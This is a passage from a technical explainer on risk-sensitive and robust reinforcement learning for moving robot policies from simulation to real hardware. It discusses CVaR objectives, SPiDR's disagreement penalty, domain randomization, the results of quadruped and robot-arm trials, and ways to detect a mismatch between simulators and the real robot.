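where z is a running estimate of the ε-quantile. Suppose ε = 0.25, λ = 0.5 and z = 10. A rollout with a return of 12 is above the quantile and keeps its weight of 12. A rollout with a return of 6 is 4 below it, so its weight is 6 − 2 × 4 = −2. The update makes bad rollouts less likely but still learns from good ones, which EPOpt would discard.

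Zeng and Dixit make two changes to stabilize training. They clip the penalty as PPO clips its main objective, so a few terrible rollouts cannot cause a very large update. They also cut rollouts short and use the critic's estimate for the rest of the return, so thousands of parallel simulations don't have to wait for their episodes to end.

At each training update, the limit β becomes 0.3 times the current ε-quantile of returns plus 0.7 times its previous value. CVaR can't exceed the quantile, so once returns level off, the policy's CVaR normally stays below β. This is deliberate, so that training continues to optimize the worst returns. But λ then tends to rise to its maximum, after which training maximizes the mean plus a fixed multiple of CVaR. In practice, the method is closer to a weighted compromise between the mean and the tail than to a guarantee of any particular minimum.

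They compared the method with four others at ε = 0.25, using ten training runs each. The method learned more slowly than PPO at first but ended with a similar mean return. An earlier version of the constrained method, without the two stabilizing changes, was unstable and converged more slowly. Return capping and a distributional version of PPO, which both maximize CVaR directly, behaved similarly for most of training and learned less from successful rollouts. The comparison measured mean return in the training environment, which these two methods do not try to maximize, so it does not show that their tail returns were worse.

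Zeng and Dixit also compared PPO with policies at five tail levels ε, from 0.05 to 0.75, in eight altered simulations. Smaller values of ε did better with drifting velocity readings, delayed commands, rough ground and random pushes. At ε = 0.05, the mean and tail return were nearly twice those of PPO, the paper's headline figure, but only in the first two of these settings. The policy with ε = 0.25 was best when friction varied or observations arrived late, and PPO was best on a 20-degree slope and with altered joint gains.

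### The trials on the Unitree Go2

Zeng and Dixit tested three policies on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot: one trained with PPO and two trained with their method, at ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.25. All three were trained on flat ground with the same randomization, network and settings, so the differences between them come from the CVaR constraint or from chance variation between training runs.

The robot walked back and forth on a flat floor, crossed a ramp, and walked on artificial turf that hid soft football cones 11 centimetres high. On the turf, a trial counted as a success if the robot stayed on its feet and followed commands for 80 seconds. Cameras measured the robot's velocity, and the researchers added the same artificial noise to its observations as in training. Each cell gives the success rate, then the reward per second:

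| Surface | CVaR constraint, ε = 0.05 | CVaR constraint, ε = 0.25 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor | 100% / 1.05 | 100% / 1.31 | 100% / 1.35 |
| Ramp | 55% / 0.95 | 70% / 1.32 | 30% / 1.18 |
| Turf with hidden cones | 85% / 1.01 | 60% / 1.14 | 55% / 1.09 |

PPO scored slightly higher on the flat floor, where no policy failed, and had the lowest success rate on both difficult surfaces. A tail objective should produce this pattern. The ramp and the cones were absent from training, so the benefit extended to conditions outside the ensemble.

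The most cautious policy was more stable than PPO but slower. On the flat floor it took 18 seconds on average, compared with PPO's 12, and its reward rate was 22 per cent lower. On the ramp it took short steps and failed to climb in 30 per cent of trials. When the researchers commanded a speed of 1 metre per second, the robot stopped advancing on the ramp, and also on the turf when a cone trapped one of its feet. The policy with ε = 0.25 took larger steps and could step over the cones. PPO moved faster but was more likely to lose its balance, particularly when walking down the ramp or hitting a cone.

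The evidence is still thin. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy on each surface, but most of the success rates on the difficult surfaces are impossible with 15 trials, and all of them are possible with 20. Assuming 20 trials, the ε = 0.25 policy succeeded 14 times on the ramp and PPO succeeded 6 times. Two equally reliable policies would produce a gap at least that large about 3 per cent of the time. On the turf, the ε = 0.05 policy succeeded 17 times and PPO 11 times, and equally reliable policies would produce a gap at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. The turf results for ε = 0.25 and PPO are too close to distinguish.

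The researchers apparently tested one trained network for each setting, and two networks trained with the same objective can also perform differently on a ramp. The tail objective could be responsible for the whole difference, but a lucky training run could also explain part of it. More trials with the same networks would not distinguish between these explanations.

### Letting the robot choose its risk level

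No single policy was best on all three surfaces, so Zeng and Dixit let the robot choose among them by trial. They treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. The software gives each policy a score and runs the policy with the highest one:

score = m + √(2vL/N) + 3BL/N

Here m is the policy's average return over N tries, v is the variance of those returns, B is the range of possible returns, and L is a logarithmic factor that grows slowly over time. The formula's last two terms are large for a policy with few tries, so the software keeps testing it until its average is reliable enough to rule it out. The robot only needs to measure the reward, not friction or terrain.

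In seven trials on each surface, the software settled on PPO for the flat floor and ε = 0.25 for the ramp within 5,000 time steps, or about two minutes. On the turf, it had not settled on one policy by then. It was selecting ε = 0.25 in 53 per cent of cases and PPO in 47 per cent, and had stopped selecting ε = 0.05, the policy with the highest success rate on that surface.

This choice follows from the reward, which depends mostly on how well the robot follows the commanded speed. The policy with ε = 0.05 received the least reward per second. Each try lasted only ten time steps, a fifth of a second, so a fall affected few tries. Over a full 80-second trial, the order would probably change, because the policy with ε = 0.05 stayed up for 77 seconds on average, compared with 59 for ε = 0.25 and 64 for PPO. If the reported reward rates apply to the time before a fall, ε = 0.05 has the highest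 total reward, about 78, compared with 67 for ε = 0.25 and 70 for PPO.

Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their selection rule does not favour safer policies with lower rewards. It also requires running the less reliable policies on the robot to evaluate them. That may be acceptable for a small quadruped on turf, but it is a poor way to choose a risk level for a machine that breaks when it falls. Engineers could penalise falls in the score or use longer trials, although either would slow the selection.

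### RAMU and SPiDR on a race car and a quadruped

RAMU, Queeney and Benosman's method, applies a risk measure at every transition. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a real Unitree Go1 quadruped as a baseline for its own method, also called SPiDR. RAMU followed the commands in 12 per cent of trials, with a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, and fell in the rest. SPiDR completed every trial without falling.

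RAMU's failure is weak evidence against risk measures, because RAMU trained in a single nominal simulator with its default settings, while SPiDR trained on a randomized ensemble. As and colleagues believe the lack of randomization was the main reason RAMU failed, and note that RAMU might transfer better if combined with randomization, but they did not test this. The two methods performed about equally well on the simulated benchmark tasks that RAMU's developers had also used.

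The comparison between SPiDR and ordinary domain randomization is more useful because it isolates the effect of pessimism on hardware. SPiDR penalizes actions for which the simulators in the ensemble predict different next states, and setting the penalty's weight to zero gives ordinary domain randomization. However, SPiDR's pessimism is not CVaR, and it applies to a safety cost instead of the return.

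For the Go1, the cost counted the time steps in which any joint came too close to the end of its range, where the legs can collide. For a remote-controlled race car, it penalized leaving the permitted area and hitting obstacles, with larger penalties for faster collisions. Each method had five training runs, and each policy had ten trials on the Go1 or five on the car.

Policies from ordinary randomization met the safety limits in simulation but clearly exceeded them on both robots. SPiDR stayed within the limits on both. On the Go1 it earned about as much reward as ordinary randomization, and on the car it earned more, because the less cautious policies often overshot the target. When the researchers repeated the Go1 test with PPO as the learning algorithm, SPiDR again met the limit on the robot, while ordinary randomization met it only in simulation.

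As and colleagues also trained the car's policy with a stricter safety limit instead of the penalty. This lowered the cost on the real car, but not enough, even with a training limit of zero. Training had not reached zero cost in simulation either, so stricter limits might still work with a better optimizer.

SPiDR's good balance of safety and speed comes partly from tuning the penalty weight on the real robot, an advantage that a policy without any robot data would not have. SPiDR recommends starting with a large weight and lowering it until the measured cost approaches the limit. The first, most cautious policy needs no robot data.

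### Hardware results from 2026

Recent hardware tests add more evidence about randomization than about training on the worst cases. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, policies trained without randomization or sensor noise made the robot vibrate strongly and fall immediately. In simulation, such a policy had survived 95 per cent of runs at one difficulty level, compared with 91 and 94 per cent for two policies trained with randomization. These scores are not strictly comparable, because the policy trained without randomization was also tested without noise, but they did not indicate that it would fail on the real robot.

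*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* reports a humanoid test that repeated the comparison over several training runs. The researchers changed the robot's feet, attached extra batteries and commanded it to walk at 0.4 metres per second on a soft gym mat. With ordinary domain randomization, the policies from every training run collapsed on the robot. Policies trained with random forces behaved erratically and differed from run to run. The paper's own method, which disturbs the joint torques during training, kept the robot walking steadily in every run. A single lucky network therefore cannot explain the result, though it could explain the Go2 result, because that comparison was not repeated across training runs.

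In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapt a learned model of a two-legged robot to the conditions it has to work in, instead of relying on a fixed range of conditions. They report competitive performance with a payload of up to 80 per cent of the robot's weight and on an oiled surface. Comparing this method on those tasks with a policy trained on the worst cases would be informative, because EPOpt was designed for heavy loads and slippery floors.

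### What trials on one robot can measure

One robot corresponds to a single draw from the source distribution, so repeated trials on it do not measure the quantity that EPOpt maximizes. Forty trials on the ball balancer show how a policy performs with that plate and those motors, but they give no information about its performance on the worst fifth of possible ball balancers unless this one is among them.

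A tail objective can work as intended and still look slightly worse on a real robot. On Rajeswaran and colleagues' simulated hopper, lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 raised the 25th percentile of the return by almost 1,300 but lowered the median by 175. If both policies find the same models hard, the tail-trained policy is better on a little less than half of the models and worse on the rest. Its gains are often more than 1,000, while its losses are usually a few hundred at most. An engineer who compared the two policies on a single robot would then have a slightly better than even chance of concluding that ordinary averaging is superior.

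Changing the conditions around one robot is more informative, and the Go2 trials did this with the ramp and the hidden cones. The flat floor alone would have favoured PPO. Among the studies in the table, only those trials compare a tail objective with the same randomized training without it:

| Study | Robot and trials | Baseline | Result on hardware | Does it isolate the tail objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
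| Lowrey and colleagues | Three Phantom robots, 10 runs per policy | True mass; one wrong mass | Ensemble nearly as accurate as the true mass | No, it maximized the average |
| Muratore and colleagues | Ball balancer, 40 trials per policy; cart-pole, 10 | SPOTA; PPO in one simulator | EPOpt and SPOTA mostly worked; PPO almost always failed | No, EPOpt at ε = 1 is missing |
| Shi and colleagues | Aliengo, number of trials not given | None on hardware | Recovered from pushes and missed steps | No |
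| Zeng and Dixit | Go2, 15 trials stated per policy and surface | PPO with the same randomization | More successes on ramp and turf, less reward on flat floor | Yes, but apparently with one network per setting |
| As and colleagues | Race car, 5 trials per policy; Go1, 10 | Ordinary randomization; RAMU on the Go1 | SPiDR met the safety limits; RAMU mostly fell | No, RAMU trained without randomization |
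| *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* | Bicycle robot, trials of this comparison not given | Training without randomization | Fell at once without randomization | No, it compares randomization with none |
| *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* | Humanoid, several training runs | Ordinary randomization; random forces | Only torque disturbances gave steady walking | No, it compares kinds of randomization |

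## When the real robot lies outside the ensemble

The Go2 trials included a ramp and hidden cones that were absent from training, and the policies trained with a CVaR constraint succeeded more often there than PPO did. The objective did not guarantee this, because CVaR covers only systems to which the source distribution gives some probability. A real robot can lie outside that set in two ways.

The real robot can lie outside the ensemble in two ways. First, one of its parameters can have a value beyond the sampled range. If training draws torso masses from 3 to 9 and the real torso has a mass of 10, the simulator could reproduce the robot, but no training episode does. Widening the range can fix this. Second, the robot can have an effect that the simulator doesn't model, such as the worn plastic gear on the cart-pole. No setting of mass, friction or delay reproduces worn gear teeth, so the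 simulator needs new equations.

Changing ε helps with neither, because the adversary in CVaR's dual form can rescale a model's probability but cannot raise it from zero. Even as ε approaches 0, the policy trains on the worst model inside the support. A smaller ε therefore makes the policy more cautious only about the dangers that engineers put into the ensemble.

### Protection by accident

A policy may still cope with a robot outside the ensemble if it learned the behavior it needs from variation in a different parameter. Suppose a robot arm trains in simulation to push a box of exactly 1 kilogram, with friction coefficients between 0.2 and 0.8. Sliding the box takes between 2.0 and 7.8 newtons. A real box of 1.5 kilograms on a table with friction 0.4 needs 5.9 newtons, the same as the simulated box at friction 0.6, so the policy can probably push it. On a table with friction 0.7, the real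 box needs 10.3 newtons, which is more than any training episode required.

The simulated box at friction 0.6 is also an incomplete match, because the real box slides 1.5 times as far once the arm loses contact. Stopping distance depends on friction, not mass, so no simulated box is both as hard to push and as slow to stop as the real one. Training on the tail is more likely to help if the worst cases were high-friction tables, where the policy practised pushing hard. If they were slippery tables, it practised pushing gently and may not move the heavy box at all.

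Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this kind of protection on the hopper. They fixed the torso mass at 6 in every training model, varied friction, damping and joint inertia as before, and trained at ε = 0.1. They then tested the policy on hoppers with other torso masses. It was robust over a broad range of masses, though a narrower range than when the mass also varied during training.

They describe this as robustness to unmodelled effects, but the mismatch was mild. The test hopper ran in the same simulator and obeyed the same equations as the training hoppers. It differed only in its mass, which the simulator could have varied during training. They also compared the policy only with one trained on a single model. Without a comparison with an ensemble policy trained at ε = 1 and the same fixed mass, we cannot tell whether the tail objective or the variation in the other three parameters produced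 the tolerance.

Other simulated tests were less encouraging. In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) trained policies for a cart-pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, and measured how often they stayed within a safety limit when a physical parameter changed. Policies trained in one simulator were safe in 51 per cent of cases. Randomizing the parameter that later changed raised this to 76 per cent. Randomizing a different parameter gave only 55 per cent, with about the same average safety cost as no randomization, so it provided almost no protection. These policies were trained on average performance, and a tail objective might have done somewhat better.

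Widening the range of a parameter does not reliably make up for missing physics either. As and colleagues trained policies for a simulated race car on a simple model of its motion and tested them in a simulator that added tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. They widened the range of the throttle parameter, which controls how fast the car can go, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The policies broke the safety limit at every width.

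### Accurate simulators, unsafe policy

Even small errors in the simulators can make a policy unsafe. In an example by As and colleagues, every simulator can be arbitrarily close to reality, yet the policy trained on the simulators' average breaks a safety limit.

A robot chooses once between a bold and a careful action, and then stays for ever in one of two states. The *risky* state earns a reward of 1 and a safety cost of 1 at every step, and the other state earns nothing and costs nothing. With an error of 5 percentage points, the chances of ending up in the risky state are:

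| Action | In every simulator | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 55% | 60% |
| Careful | 50% | 55% |

The safety limit is set at the cost corresponding to a 55 per cent chance. In simulation, the bold action exactly meets the limit and earns more than the careful one, so training selects it. On the real robot, the bold action exceeds the limit and only the careful action is safe. The same happens with an error of 1 or 0.1 points if the limit is adjusted to match. Because all the simulators in the example are identical, the model-level CVaR equals the average at every ε, so training on a tail objective would also select the bold action.

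The violation shrinks with the error. If costs count for 1 per cent less at each later step (a discount factor γ of 0.99), the bold policy's real cost is 59.4, which exceeds the limit of 54.45 by 4.95. With an error of 0.1 points, the excess would be about 0.1. The example therefore shows that an optimizer uses up whatever the limit allows and leaves no margin for error, not that tiny errors cause large violations.

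As and colleagues then bound the real cost of any policy:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average W

W is the *Wasserstein distance* between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. The formula averages W over the simulators and over the states and actions that the policy visits in them. L is the largest change in the real future cost per unit of distance between two states, so it already includes the effect of one error on all later costs. Dividing by 1 − γ turns the discounted average of W into a discounted total over all steps. The γ in the numerator is there because an error in the next state affects costs only from the following step onward.

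The bound is exact in the counterexample. A probability of 0.05 has to move a distance of 1. This matters only at the first step, which has a weight of 0.01 in the average, so the average W is 0.0005. L is 100, the difference in future cost between the two final states. The added term is therefore 0.99 × 100 / 0.01 × 0.0005 = 4.95, which is the amount by which the simulators underestimated the cost.

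The bound may be very loose for a walking robot, because a small change in where a foot lands can determine whether the robot falls, which makes L large. The bound also assumes that L is finite.

### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

Nobody can calculate W without data from the real robot, so SPiDR replaces it with something that engineers can measure in simulation. At each step the software gives the same state and action to n simulators with different parameters and records the next state that each one predicts. It adds up the variances of the coordinates of the next state, calls the sum v, and trains on a higher cost:

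penalized cost = cost + λv

The policy then avoids situations in which the simulators disagree. In a task where a cart swings a pole upright, disagreement grew with the size of the motor command and peaked when the pole was nearly upright, where small differences in the physics have large effects. Eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within the limit in the three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

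An error that every simulator shares does not show up in v, because it doesn't make their predictions differ. For example, if they all leave out the voltage drop of a weak battery, they all overestimate the torque.

The counterexample is a useful test, although As and colleagues do not use it as one. If the two final states are numbered 1 and 2, the variance of the next state is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 for the bold action and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the careful one, so the penalty is slightly larger for the careful action. The simulators are identical, so all of this variance comes from chance within each simulator.

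The penalty still has an effect here because it adds nearly the same cost to both actions, which works like a tighter limit. But it makes the policy safe only if λ is exactly 19.8. With a smaller λ, the trained policy chooses the bold action too often to meet the real limit. With a larger λ, no policy can meet the limit used in training. The correct value is proportional to the error that all the simulators share, which nobody knows. If the transitions were deterministic, v would be zero and no value of λ would help.

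The formal guarantee covers this problem only by assuming a limit on it. As and colleagues prove that W is at most the sum of a multiple of v, a multiple of a constant, and terms that shrink as n grows. The constant is an assumed limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real transitions and the ensemble's average transitions, and any error the simulators share has to fit within it. The divergence is infinite if the robot can reach a next state to which no simulator gives any probability, so the assumption excludes any robot with even one transition outside the ensemble's support. They also assume that the predicted next states always have some minimum spread, and acknowledge that v underestimates the mismatch when the spread collapses.

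In practice the penalty worked better than this suggests. On the simulated race car, where the training physics lacked tyre forces, SPiDR was the only method tested that met the safety limit. In all six simulated tasks the penalty at least matched the amount by which simulation underestimated the cost, though only barely on a walking humanoid. The robot trials also went well, with a λ that the researchers had refined on the robots.

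A plausible reason is that the simulators' predictions differ most where the motion is sensitive to small changes, as in a fast corner, and effects missing from the simulators also do the most damage there. This correlation may not hold for every missing effect. A slowly emptying battery, for example, affects a steady walk as much as a fast corner.

### Random forces instead of parameter ranges

Another response is to disturb the simulated motion directly instead of listing parameters. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, compared the two approaches on three tasks for a Sawyer robot arm: reaching a point above a table, pushing a puck to a target, and tilting a plate so that an object slid to a goal. One group of policies trained with 31 to 67 randomized simulator parameters, depending on the task. Another trained in a single simulator that applied new random forces to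 the robot and the objects at every time step, which left only 7 to 13 ranges to set.

The table counts results on the real arm for policies that see only the current observation:

| Training | Reaching, successes of 21 | Pushing, successes of 21 | Sliding, successes of 7 | Sliding, falls off the plate of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed simulator | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Randomized parameters | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
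| Random forces | 18 | 17 | 1 | 4 |
| Random forces, observation noise and delays | 15 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Random forces gave the highest success rate in all three tasks. In pushing, the difference from randomized parameters is too large to be chance, but in reaching, two equally good policies would differ by that much about 16 per cent of the time. In the sliding task, an engineer with a fragile object would prefer the policy trained with randomized parameters, which never delivered the object but also never dropped it. The policy trained with random forces was aggressive and dropped the object in four of seven trials.

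Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces are no worse than randomized parameters, partly because the ranking was less clear when measured by total reward. Although they deliberately limited the tuning for each task, the parameter ranges took several days to set, compared with a few hours for the force ranges.

Random forces can approximate effects that no parameter covers, since any missing physics eventually shows up as an unexpected acceleration. But forces that change at every step approximate steady errors poorly. Suppose each force is drawn independently and uniformly between −F and F. Averaged over 80 steps, or eight seconds at the arm's control rate, the force has a standard deviation of 0.065F. A gear that drags with a constant force of half F is almost eight standard deviations from the mean of zero, so training would almost never include an average force that large,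 and reweighting the rollouts by a factor of ten would not change that. Drawing one force per episode and holding it constant would cover such errors better, for the same reason that EPOpt draws its parameters once per episode.

The result does not hold for every robot either. In the humanoid test with altered feet and a soft mat, policies trained with random forces behaved erratically.

### Moving the next state

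CVaR reweights outcomes that the simulators already produce. Queeney and colleagues let an adversary move them instead. For each recorded transition from state s to next state s′, a neural network chooses a number k for each coordinate, and training uses the altered next state

s + (1 + k)(s′ − s)

The network sets k to lower the predicted reward or raise the predicted safety cost, with the average size of k limited to 2 per cent in the experiments. The name *optimal transport perturbations* comes from the mathematics of moving probability at the least cost. Queeney and colleagues prove that finding the worst transition model within a given transport cost is equivalent to shifting sampled next states in this way. The method uses the shifted states only to estimate future reward and safety cost, so the robot's simulated episodes do not change.

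The adversary can move a next state to a place where the simulator never puts it, so it escapes the rule that zero probability stays zero. But the formula only scales the predicted change in state, s′ − s, so the adversary can exaggerate or weaken a motion but cannot start one. If the simulator predicts that a foot sticks to the floor, the foot's sideways position does not change, s′ − s is zero, and no value of k makes the foot slip.

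Across five simulated tasks, policies trained with optimal transport perturbations were safe in 87 per cent of test cases, compared with 80 per cent for RAMU, a statistically significant difference. Policies trained against an adversary that took over the robot's actions a tenth of the time were safe in 88 per cent. But they earned 5 per cent less reward than policies trained with no protection, while those trained with optimal transport perturbations earned 6 per cent more. The optimal transport method needs one training simulator and no list of parameters. The tests changed physical parameters inside the same simulator, so they measured protection against unexpected parameter values but did not test worn gears or missing tyre forces.

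### Policies that infer their conditions

A policy with memory can also try to work out what robot it is controlling. If an arm pushes a box and the box barely moves, the next push can be harder. Iannotta and colleagues tested this on a Franka arm that pushed boxes across three surfaces. A second network summarized recent motion into a few numbers, the *context*, and passed them to the policy. They trained that network in three ways: to estimate the simulator parameters, to help another network predict the next state, or simply to improve the policy. Each percentage is the average success rate on the real arm over three trained policies, with 60 pushes per test:

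| Policy | Evenly loaded boxes | Unevenly loaded boxes |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 69% | 32% |
| Context trained to estimate parameters | 71% | 33% |
| Context trained to predict the next state | 78% | 48% |
| Context trained to improve the policy | 78% | 31% |

Context helped, but estimating the parameters hardly did. This may be partly because the estimator can only output a parameter setting, even when no setting fits the robot. The 31 per cent in the last row includes one training run that failed even in simulation.

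The real boxes weighed between 276 and 824 grams, well inside the training range of 100 grams to 1 kilogram. The best method still dropped from 99 per cent in simulation to 78 per cent on the robot with the evenly loaded boxes. Some of that loss probably comes from effects that the randomized parameters do not reproduce. Iannotta and colleagues say the approach assumes that parameter tuning can bring the simulator close to reality.

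Valassakis and colleagues found the opposite on their Sawyer arm. With the same randomized parameters, a policy with memory reached the target in 3 of 21 trials, compared with 13 for a policy without memory, although both had succeeded 99 per cent of the time in simulation. A policy that first made ten probing movements succeeded once. They suggest that episodes of six to eight seconds were too short to learn much about the dynamics, and they point out that different parameter combinations can produce the same motion. When the real robot lies outside the ensemble, the inference network also receives motion unlike anything in its training, so its output can be arbitrary and mislead the policy. A policy without memory does not use such an output.

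In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) combine context inference with a tail level that changes during deployment. Their policy infers a context from recent transitions, and a distributional critic estimates the whole distribution of future safety cost. Early in deployment, the robot chooses actions by their average cost over a small fraction of the worst outcomes (a CVaR of cost). The fraction grows as data accumulate, so the robot becomes less cautious. In their tests, the fraction levelled off at about 0.75 because increasing it further made almost no difference to the cost.

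They tested the method only in simulation. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, its average cost after deployment was 8.9, compared with 11.2 for SPiDR and 35.9 for ordinary domain randomization. It also earned more reward than SPiDR. Domain randomization earned the most reward, but at more than three times the permitted cost. In a driving task with a limit of 20, the method's cost was 16.8, compared with 18.5 for SPiDR and 21.6 for domain randomization.

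Reducing caution as data accumulates suits epistemic uncertainty, but the safety argument requires the real environment to fall within the randomization distribution. Han and Feng also set the schedule for reducing caution in advance, using simulations of how quickly the inference error shrinks with more data. If no context describes the real robot, the error may stop shrinking while the schedule continues to reduce caution. Basing the tail level on how well the inferred context predicts the robot's motion would be safer than basing it on the number of transitions collected.

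### What the theory of randomization assumes

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that a policy trained purely in simulation can come close to the best possible policy for the real system. They measure the gap in total return between the two policies over H time steps, which is at most H. For a policy with the best average return over the ensemble, the gap grows about as fast as √H. If the ensemble is a finite set of clearly different simulators, the gap grows no faster than the cube of log H. In both cases, the average gap per step approaches zero as episodes get longer.

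These bounds assume that the real system is one of the simulators in the set. The argument depends on this because it uses a policy with memory, which can identify the simulator from the first part of an episode and then act almost optimally for it. If the robot matches none of the simulators, the policy has no correct one to identify, and the theorem gives no bound.

Two other conditions matter even when the real robot lies inside the set. First, the policy has to use its history, which EPOpt's hopper policy does not, because it sees only the current state. Second, the system must be able to get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time. A walking robot that cannot stand up after a fall violates this condition. It may fall before it has worked out which floor it is on, and then it can no longer use that information. Chen and colleagues prove that without this condition the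 gap can grow in proportion to H.

The bound by As and colleagues holds even when the robot is outside the set, but it depends on the distance W. The guarantee for fitted distributions, by Fickinger and colleagues, requires that some parameter setting reproduce the robot exactly. None of these results lets an engineer conclude from simulation alone that a policy will be safe on a robot outside the ensemble.

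### Noticing the mismatch in robot data

Engineers therefore have to look for the mismatch in measurements. Valassakis and colleagues ran a simple hand-written controller several times on the real arm and the same number of times in randomized simulators, then overlaid the two sets of trajectories in plots. They used the plots to adjust the parameter ranges by eye, but engineers can also use them to spot when the robot lies outside the ensemble.

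Engineers can make the comparison less subjective by ranking the robot's result among the simulators' results. Suppose they run the same motion once on the robot and once in each of 240 sampled simulators, and record how far the box moves. If the robot were another draw from the ensemble, the probability that its distance would be the largest or smallest of all 241 would be 2/241, or 0.8 per cent, so an extreme rank is good evidence of a mismatch. If they compare ten measurements, the chance that at least one is extreme by luck can be as high as 8 per cent, so it is better to choose a few measurements beforehand.

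An ordinary rank proves much less. In the pushing example, the 1.5-kilogram box needs the same force as a simulated box with higher friction, so a force reading alone would look normal. Also measuring how far the box slides after contact would expose the difference.

Engineers can fit the parameters separately to several motions to tell an out-of-range parameter from an unmodelled effect. If every motion gives a best value at the same end of the range, the true value probably lies beyond that end, and they should widen the range. If slow pushes give a friction of 0.3 and fast pushes give 0.5, no single value is right, and the simulator probably needs a friction law that depends on speed. Errors that grow during the day suggest something like heat, wear or a falling battery voltage. An omitted effect can also push a fitted value to the end of its range, so engineers should check whether the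 value refitted over the wider range predicts a motion that was not part of the fit.

Refitting the distribution by Bayes' rule, as EPOpt does, can hide the fact that no simulator in the ensemble matches the real robot. The rule divides all the weights by their sum, so it compares parameter settings only with each other. Suppose the recorded trajectory has likelihoods of 10⁻⁵⁰, 10⁻⁵³ and 10⁻⁵⁶ under three friction values. The first value receives 99.9 per cent of the weight, which looks like a confident measurement. But if trajectories generated by the simulator typically have a likelihood of about 10⁻²⁰, all three values fit badly. Engineers can check for this by comparing the likelihoods before the division with those of simulated recordings of the same length.

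These checks apply only to the motions in the recording. Data from a slow, scripted push is of little use for judging a fast policy that makes and breaks contact. The policy's own first runs, at low speed or with a safety line, provide better data. Valassakis and colleagues adjusted their randomization ranges until the simulated trajectories varied about as much as the real ones, but their policy with randomized parameters reached the target 99 per cent of the time in simulation and 62 per cent on the arm.
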